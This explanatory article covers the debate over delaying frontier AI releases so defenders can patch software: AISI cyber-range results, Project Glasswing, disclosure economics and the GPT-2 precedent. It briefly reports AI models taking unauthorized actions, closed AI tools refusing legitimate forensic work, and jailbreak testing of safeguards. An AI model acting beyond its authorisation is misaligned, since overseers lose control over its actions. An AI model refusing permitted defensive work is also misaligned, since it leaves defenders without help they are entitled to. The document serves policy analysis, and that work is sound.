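# Competitive and geopolitical pressure against delaying frontier AI models for cyber hardening

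## What it means to hold a model back for cyber hardening

Holding back an AI model for cyber hardening means delaying the general release of a finished model so that people who write and run software can fix flaws in their software before attackers can use the model to find them. This became a practical matter in 2026. By then, frontier models, the most capable general AI models, could find and exploit flaws faster than most organisations repair them. The American companies Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models) each held models back that year. They did so for different lengths of time and for different reasons, which press reports often conflated.

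Holding a model back puts its developer at a disadvantage, because others keep building in the meantime. It also keeps the capability from others only until a rival releases an equally capable model. Most of the dispute over holds concerns that time limit.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. An exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of it. Writing exploits used to require scarce skill, so many flaws went unexploited for years. Attackers often have to combine several flaws in a chain. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* lists building such chains among the tasks the company trained a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to do.

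A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The maker publishes it, and then every user has to install it or let the machine do so. Security people call a flaw a zero-day when the maker does not yet know about it, so no patch exists (the maker has had zero days to respond). An n-day is a flaw the maker patched some number of days ago that remains on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Publishing a patch can put those owners at greater risk for a while, because anyone who studies it can see roughly what was wrong.

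The attacks of late 2026 relied on older weaknesses rather than zero-days. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the centre found that the weaknesses were not new and that the AI tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

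Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed normally follows coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and publishing only after an agreed time. Getting the fix to users is slower. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines, which can include a wait for every product built on a shared component to adopt it. The patch adoption lag is the part of that gap in which an organisation could install the fix but hasn't yet.

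Hardening involves more than patching. New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to assume that someone will break in, watch for odd behaviour on their networks, and take as many systems as possible off the open internet. It singles out old systems and operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. British advice has become blunter. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the UK NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

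### What frontier models can do

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models on cyber ranges. These are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

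AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

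Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. One standard Windows defence was off, the patches dated from before September 2026, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real companies mostly rely on cloud services, but the simulated network had none. Haigh said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, though he added that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The comparison between the three models is more reliable than the comparison with a real company, since all three faced the same range.

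AISI also ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, meaning without the classifiers, refusals, monitoring and access checks that limit misuse. A customer of the public version would run into these safeguards, but a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would not. The Zero Energy figures are therefore a fair guide to what a stolen copy could do, but a poor guide to what a subscriber could do.

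OpenAI's own ratings support the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety testing. OpenAI later gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it built to find and exploit flaws, up from High for its previous cyber model. According to company figures reported by The Indian Express, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. It also helped build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which much of the internet runs. Of these, 588 were new and 360 were already known, so the model is useful against known flaws (n-days) as well as new ones (zero-days). These are OpenAI's figures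 for its own product, although Mozilla's severity ratings and the fixes it has begun to release are an outside check on some of them.

### Four things the press calls a delay

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described both companies as releasing models first to select partners, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but not stopping. Each of these measures affects defenders differently.

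**Postponing training** delays the model's creation, so in the meantime nobody can misuse or steal it. Defenders gain time, but they cannot use the model to look for flaws.

**Limiting internal use** means restricting how the developer's own staff may use a model that already exists. The worry is what the model might do inside the company's systems, or how fast it might help build its successor. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before staff use it for research into more capable models. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

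**Restricted release** gives a model to chosen organisations before anyone else, usually for defensive work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. OpenAI has an ongoing programme called Daybreak, which it runs partly because defenders complained that ordinary models kept refusing their legitimate requests. Daybreak's Blue tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails, and its Red tier offers models trained specially for authorised vulnerability research and security testing. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a few Red tier customers, and the rest were to get it over some weeks.

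**Withholding general release** keeps the model from the public. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra over the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A hold, in the strict sense, is a period in which a developer keeps a finished model from general release so that others can prepare their defences. In practice it also requires a restricted release, because if the developer shows the model to nobody, software makers get extra weeks but no new information about where their flaws are.

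### Three reasons to wait

The reason for delay that gives hardening its name is to allow time for software to be patched. Defenders with early access search their code for vulnerabilities and report them under coordinated disclosure. Software makers write fixes, users install them, and general release follows. OpenAI has started doing this with GPT-6 Cyber, sending 304 critical findings with proposed patches to the Linux maintainers. Installing the fixes is up to an enormous number of organisations that no AI developer controls, so it is hard to say when a delay of this kind has achieved its purpose.

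A developer may instead delay release to improve the model's own safeguards, for example by training better classifiers to catch customers who want help with an attack. The company can solve this problem and test the solution in-house. But these safeguards do not prevent misuse of a rival's model, and they would do little for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

The remaining reason to hold a model back is to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Because weights become a target as soon as training produces them, this reason can justify delaying training as well as release.

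Competition weakens some of these reasons for delay more than others. Suppose a rival releases a comparable model, with weak safeguards, two months into a six-month hold. Attackers can use that model instead, so the remaining four months do almost nothing for organisations that are still patching. The work on safeguards and weight security also loses some of its value, but it still keeps the company from adding a second poorly guarded model to the one already available.

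### The announcement of 30 November 2026

An essay by Anthropic's chief executive shows how easily these things are confused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry should slow down enough to get through its most dangerous stretch safely. He proposed legislation and announced several delays by Anthropic itself.

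In one case, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and the security around its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with progress by January.

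Another was an open-ended pause in the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Several outlets confused the six-week training delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was holding back its latest model for six more weeks of work on safeguards, though his article also quotes the passage that makes the release pause depend on classifiers and gives no date for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a training delay under a headline about a release. The Associated Press report carried by WPXI gave the correct pretraining dates, and the CNN story in Scripps News' *Anthropic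 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the two measures.

The distinction matters because Amodei did not cite giving the world time to patch as a reason for any of these delays. He attributed the later training run to weight security and alignment, the release pause to misuse classifiers, and the internal limit to monitoring. Alignment work is closest to the case for better safeguards, since it changes the model rather than the software around it. The most widely reported AI delay of the year is therefore weak evidence that a company would hold a finished model for outsiders' benefit, though outsiders may gain some time from it anyway. The delays did not affect models already on sale, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

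The same newsletter describes a verification problem that applies to any voluntary delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" to guard against theft of the weights. The newsletter concludes that the schedule really did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but that Anthropic is the only source for the dates.

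### Who would have to agree

American laboratories are the first to decide whether to hold a model back, and they watch each other closely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Amodei argues that a six-week delay is a substantial concession because, by his estimate, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

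Several Chinese developers also publish their leading models as open weights. Once people have downloaded these models, the developers cannot withdraw access as they could if the models ran only on their own servers. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own flaw-finding system, and argues that skills like those of Mythos are likely to spread to other models.

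Governments can test models, as AISI does, and could require delays or negotiate them. Amodei wants American law to block the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for international agreement on guardrails, and that his government plans tougher security duties for essential services such as health, energy and water.

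The operators of those services would benefit most from a hold but have the least say over whether it happens. They run much of the old equipment that is hardest to patch. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. The centre thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028.

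So far developers have accepted short delays. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, from February to June 2026, and the postponed training run was to start six weeks late. Operators with equipment they cannot easily patch may need far longer. It is not yet clear who would agree to wait for them, for how long, or whether they would wait alone or only if their rivals had to wait too.

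## The case for holding a model until defenders have patched

People who favour a hold generally accept that dangerous hacking ability will spread whatever any one company does. Other developers will train equally capable models, open-weight versions will follow, and criminals will get some of them. But a developer can still influence who gets the ability first. If the makers of widely used software get several months with a model before anyone else, they can fix their worst flaws while attackers still have weaker tools.

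### Adaptation buffers and differential access

The policy researcher Helen Toner made this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), responding to people who wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Toner thinks that cannot work, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments can keep track of the few companies able to train the most advanced models, but they can't permanently restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive every year as more people could afford a model with that ability.

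She proposed treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She described two ways to lengthen the buffer, which are to delay wide access to an ability or to forecast the ability earlier. She warned that the buffer might still be too short, that infrastructure operators might find it very hard to overhaul their security, and that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

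Toner's buffer does not strictly require a hold. She thought it was already valuable that companies kept their most advanced models private and that openly available equivalents followed months or years later. On that view, if the developer keeps the weights and its safeguards work, the buffer can continue after a general release until attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier argued more broadly that society should reduce the harm done by AI that has already spread, since controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

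AI and security researchers Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report. It means shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. They suggested that AI developers form small, trusted coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation to test and patch software faster. Eleven months later, all three organisations joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

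Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) stress in *Beyond Glasswing* that the idea involves both restricting access and getting usable tools to defenders who lack staff and money. According to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the resources, expertise or incentives to adopt AI for security.

### What has to be true

The argument for a hold rests on four premises:

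- Finding serious flaws has become cheap, so attackers will find them soon after they get a capable model.
- The stock of serious flaws is finite, or at least falls as people fix them.
- Defenders can act on what they find before others match the model.
- The developer can confine access to people who will use the model for defence.

All four claims are empirical, so evidence could disprove any of them. The argument also depends on the value judgement that preventing attacks matters more than the benefits other users miss while they wait.

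The evidence that the model can find flaws cheaply is the strongest. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's red team, which attacks systems to test them, spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but OpenBSD's maintainers have patched the old flaw, which is good evidence that it was real.

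In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This supports the claim that finding flaws is cheap and weakens the claim that defenders had a lead, because attackers could use those models too. The lead may have been larger in writing exploits. When tested on flaws that it had found in Firefox, the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times with the same flaws. The target was a test version of part of the browser, without some of its usual defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the ability to write exploits as a primary reason for choosing a restricted release.

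The claim that the stock of flaws is finite is less well supported. Carlini and colleagues write that "there are only so many classes of vulnerabilities", but a few classes can contain a great many flaws, and programmers add more as they write new code. Carlini and colleagues also cite the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to find what breaks it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now routinely run them to protect important open-source software.

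The same history can support the opposite conclusion, that better tools may keep exposing flaws that earlier ones missed. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem. GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, though some of the later finds may be in newer code. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Rescorla, from before the present models, that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software.

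Supporters of a hold can argue that defenders need to fix only the flaws that attackers could find with the models they will get next. A hold could therefore achieve a good deal even if a much better model later found many more.

Whether defenders have enough time depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other AI developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI tests cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) placed two Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, up to 135 days (about four and a half months) can pass between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. Even for a flaw reported on the first day of a hold, that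 process could outlast the shortest of these leads, four months. Anthropic also says that progress is now limited by checking and patching flaws rather than finding them.

Few supporters claim that access can be restricted for long. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive ability but is unlikely to last. A hold needs to restrict access only for months, but access becomes less restricted as the developer helps more defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools, and vetting that many users is very different from vetting fifty.

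### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of the partners make technology that many others depend on, so a single fix can protect many users.

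Partners could use Mythos Preview to scan their own code and open-source code, to test finished programs without seeing the source, and to run simulated attacks on their own systems. Access was by invitation, and AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that it would contact customers on an approved list. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

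Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for at least 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash was far less than the credits, even though open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, whose time the credits do not pay for.

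Anthropic said it restricted the release to let defenders start securing important systems before similar models became common, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses by the public. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

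Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access but describe its drawbacks. It delays useful products, divides organisations into those with the best AI and those without, and makes a developer's claims hard to verify. Verification was a problem with Glasswing because outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* had to rely on other evidence of the model's abilities.

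### The comparison with coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure applies the same reasoning to a single flaw. The finder usually keeps it private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Landolt and colleagues say this depends on three conditions: attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and users can install the patch before attackers use it to work out an exploit. AI weakens all three, so they would delay the release of the model that finds flaws instead of the disclosure of each flaw.

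They test the idea with a game. An AI laboratory first decides who gets a model and when. A defender and an attacker then race over a set of flaws, each taking one step per round, and the quality of their AI sets the chance that a step succeeds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and publish a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. A successful attack does damage *d*(1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage it would do if no users had installed the patch and *c* is the share who have.

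Suppose both sides have AI so good that every step works the first time. The attacker finds the flaw in round one, builds the exploit in round two and attacks in round three. The defender publishes a patch in round four, and users still have to install it. Better AI for both sides therefore speeds up attack and defense but doesn't get the patch out before the attack.

Landolt and colleagues find that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, and that releasing the same model to both can leave the defender worse off. Giving defenders early access produced the best result for both defenders and the laboratory. Keeping the model from everyone did not help, because both sides then used the previous generation.

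This is a useful account of why the order of access matters, but weak evidence that a real company would choose to wait. The success rates came from a panel of language models standing in for human experts. The lab in the game cares about more than its revenue, because its payoff includes the defender's welfare. The game also has only one lab, so no rival can release a similar model during the delay.

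Unlike a hold, coordinated disclosure sets a deadline. Landolt and colleagues cite earlier work by Arora and others showing that a deadline makes software makers patch sooner. A hold without one removes some of the pressure to patch, although Anthropic's disclosure policy still sets a time limit for each flaw the company reports.

### When a hold ends

Without a stated end or a measurable goal, a hold may only postpone the harm. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown, which helps only if people use the time to prepare. They cite China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for about two years but ended in a wave of deaths because vaccination had not gone far enough. A long hold could likewise end with most software users still exposed.

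Anthropic's stated condition for ending the Mythos hold concerned safeguards, not patches. On 22 May it said it had not released such models because no company had strong enough protection against misuse. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop those safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and called the new safeguards robust enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

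Anthropic published some evidence for that confidence. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic released these results with the model, so outsiders could not have used them to predict when the hold would end. General release came 63 days after Glasswing's launch, while flaws reported on launch day could have stayed confidential until 20 August.

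Defenders kept some of their advantage. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request related to cybersecurity, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. In effect, Anthropic ended the hold on the model but kept restricting its hacking ability. There was no clear date for wider access to that ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, let security professionals apply, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

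OpenAI has relied more on widening access in stages. Ee and Kraprayoon describe its approach as broad distribution with graduated safeguards, starting with tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders. The staged rollout of GPT-6 Cyber followed a schedule for customer access, not a target for patching.

Supporters of a hold could set a more useful goal by specifying which software must be fixed, how severe a flaw must be to count, and what share of machines must have the patches. Waiting for every organisation to catch up would take years, but waiting for the main browsers and operating systems might not. Whatever the goal, a hold is useful only until a rival releases a similar model. A developer has to guess when that will happen, because rivals have no reason to share their plans.

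## The case for releasing capable models without delay

Opponents of holds mostly agree with supporters that hacking ability will spread within months, whatever any one company does. But they want to use those months to get the model to as many defenders as possible, because a developer's list of partners leaves out most of the people who maintain and protect software.

Advocates of early release mean different things by release. Some want general access as a service, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access to anyone, and can watch for misuse and close accounts. Others want developers to publish the weights, which means giving up control over how the model is used. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, champions open-weight models, but he asked Anthropic only to make Mythos "available as a service" to everyone, according to Axios' *Nvidia's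 Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). The strongest objection to early release applies mainly to published weights.

### Defenders who are not on the list

Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of users to need such tools. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that vetted access protects companies that can afford the contracts, but the open-source projects their products depend on have no comparable budget. Antipov (2026) reported in *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще* that Bitcoin and other open-source developers asked AI companies in August for early access to strong models. A developer could grant that request without releasing the model to the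 public.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further and argues that wide access would favour defence. He says defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check code with a model before shipping it. Saxe adds that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so a better model changes less for that team than for its targets. He expects attackers to use open-weight models instead of closed ones, whose developers monitor and block them.

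The argument is weak where it assumes that organisations will use the tools they have. Saxe's own list of what lets attackers in includes exposed administrator pages, missing second-factor logins and old software with known flaws. Organisations could have fixed most of those without a frontier model.

Jaya Baloo, the security chief of Aisle, which uses AI to find software flaws, accepts that restricting models can slow the spread of offensive skills and raise their cost. But in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), she objects that security staff need those skills too, because they can't judge how urgent a flaw is without knowing how someone would attack it. She compares restricted models to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects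 data, while a model that writes exploits can also do direct harm.

### Who chooses

When a developer delays a model's general release but gives some users early access, someone must decide who those users are. So far developers have mostly decided this themselves, and their choices determine whose systems get protection first. The security researcher Mark Dowd objects to large private companies deciding alone what counts as acceptable security work, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*. A developer may choose sensibly, as Anthropic arguably did by starting with the makers of widely used software, but those it leaves out cannot appeal. Its commercial partners may also have an advantage. Amazon's cloud business, for example, was both a launch partner in Project Glasswing and a channel through which approved customers got the model.

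Gatekeeping also limits what users may do once they have access. When intruders broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, closed AI tools refused to help with the forensic work because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. This account comes from NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a coalition to promote open security tools. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense told reporters that his team also keeps its vulnerability research on local models, so that sensitive flaws do not leak to an AI company.

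Some arguments for open weights are about dependence. Huang says that relying on one model creates "one single point of attack". An open letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026 similarly warned that outsiders may not be able to detect when closed models fail or are breached. Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among its signatories. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds the political argument that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user.

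Much of this case comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Huang told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips", which his company sells. The letter is also weaker evidence against holds than its length suggests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed it while selling mostly closed models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation signed it after joining Project Glasswing. These organisations evidently see no contradiction between defending open weights in general and temporarily restricting one especially capable model.

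Government control would not by itself answer the objection. In June 2026 the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos organised a letter against an American order restricting foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They asked for rules that are based on scientific evidence and a democratic process and restrict no more than public safety requires. Baloo suggests judging a restriction by whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. She cites the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the American government decides whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use.

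### Learning from broad use

Huang argues that developers should harden powerful models through testing and rapid fixes, and that openness helps because outsiders can inspect a model, expose its weaknesses and build defences. For example, staff at the research organisation Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Neither researchers nor criminals would need the model developer's permission to do this.

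Offering a model to the public as a hosted service lets the developer see how people misuse it, which a small group of trusted partners is unlikely to reveal. But if Saxe is right that attackers avoid monitored models, the developer will mostly catch careless users and learn little about capable attackers.

Broad use also tests predictions. Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, claimed in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" had someone released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, with little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. Then "Black October" brought a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine"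 is the right word for the expensive change he expects in how people make software. Disclosures are not attacks, and the surge may partly reflect defenders' work. But a month was evidently too short to judge a model's effects, and Saxe's reassurance in July that "the sky is not falling" predates the rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC saw from September.

### The older dispute over publishing flaws

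Security researchers have long argued about whether publicizing software flaws gets them fixed. Under secrecy, the finder of a flaw tells only the software's maker, who could then leave it unfixed for years while anyone who found it independently could exploit it. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish the details at once so that users could protect themselves and the maker had to act, but this told attackers about the flaw before a patch existed. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise that gives the maker time to fix the flaw but keeps the threat of publication.

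Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a body acting in the public interest that sets the protected period before a vulnerability is disclosed, and a software maker that then decides when to release its patch. The maker pays the whole cost of working faster but bears only part of the losses that users suffer while they wait, so it typically patches later than would be best for society. Shortening the protected period pushes it to patch sooner.

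Suppose that finishing a patch a week early costs the maker $300,000, and that each week of waiting costs users $1 million in expected losses while the flaw is secret. If a tenth of those losses falls on the maker, for example through lost customers, hurrying saves it only $100,000, so it waits. If publication would raise users' losses to $5 million a week, the maker's share would rise to $500,000, so it would finish before the deadline. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the threat of publication works. The threat also puts users at risk, since they bear most of the extra loss if the maker misses the deadline.

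Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves by other means, the public body can set a shorter deadline, but this may hurt the users who can't.

The result about incentives carries over to AI models fairly well. A published release date would pressure even software makers outside the partner list. It would do less for hospitals or water companies that are slow to install patches, because Arora, Telang and Xu model the software maker's delay in producing a patch.

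Other parts of the comparison between releasing a model and disclosing a software flaw do not hold. A product's maker can usually fix a flaw, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. A capable model can find flaws in thousands of products, including ones not yet written, so no patch makes it harmless. Users also learn what to protect when a flaw is published, whereas a model's release tells them only that attackers have a better tool. Finally, a company with a product to sell decides how long to hold a model, rather than a public body trying to reduce total harm.

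*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* analyses a game in which makers reveal a flaw by releasing the update that fixes it, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Revealing the flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can search for zero-days easily, because secrecy protects little if they would probably find the flaw anyway. AI makes the search easier, which strengthens the case for publishing fixes quickly. This does not show that developers should release the model quickly, because the release may make the search easier.

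### GPT-2, 2019

Both sides cite OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to publish only a small version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Many machine-learning researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and said the decision made its work harder to check, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms.

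OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says the gaps allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, several outside researchers reproduced the work in whole or in part. One of them, Conor Leahy, planned to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind.

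When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so the final release made the text only slightly more credible. Other OpenAI partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that determined people could build such models without its help.

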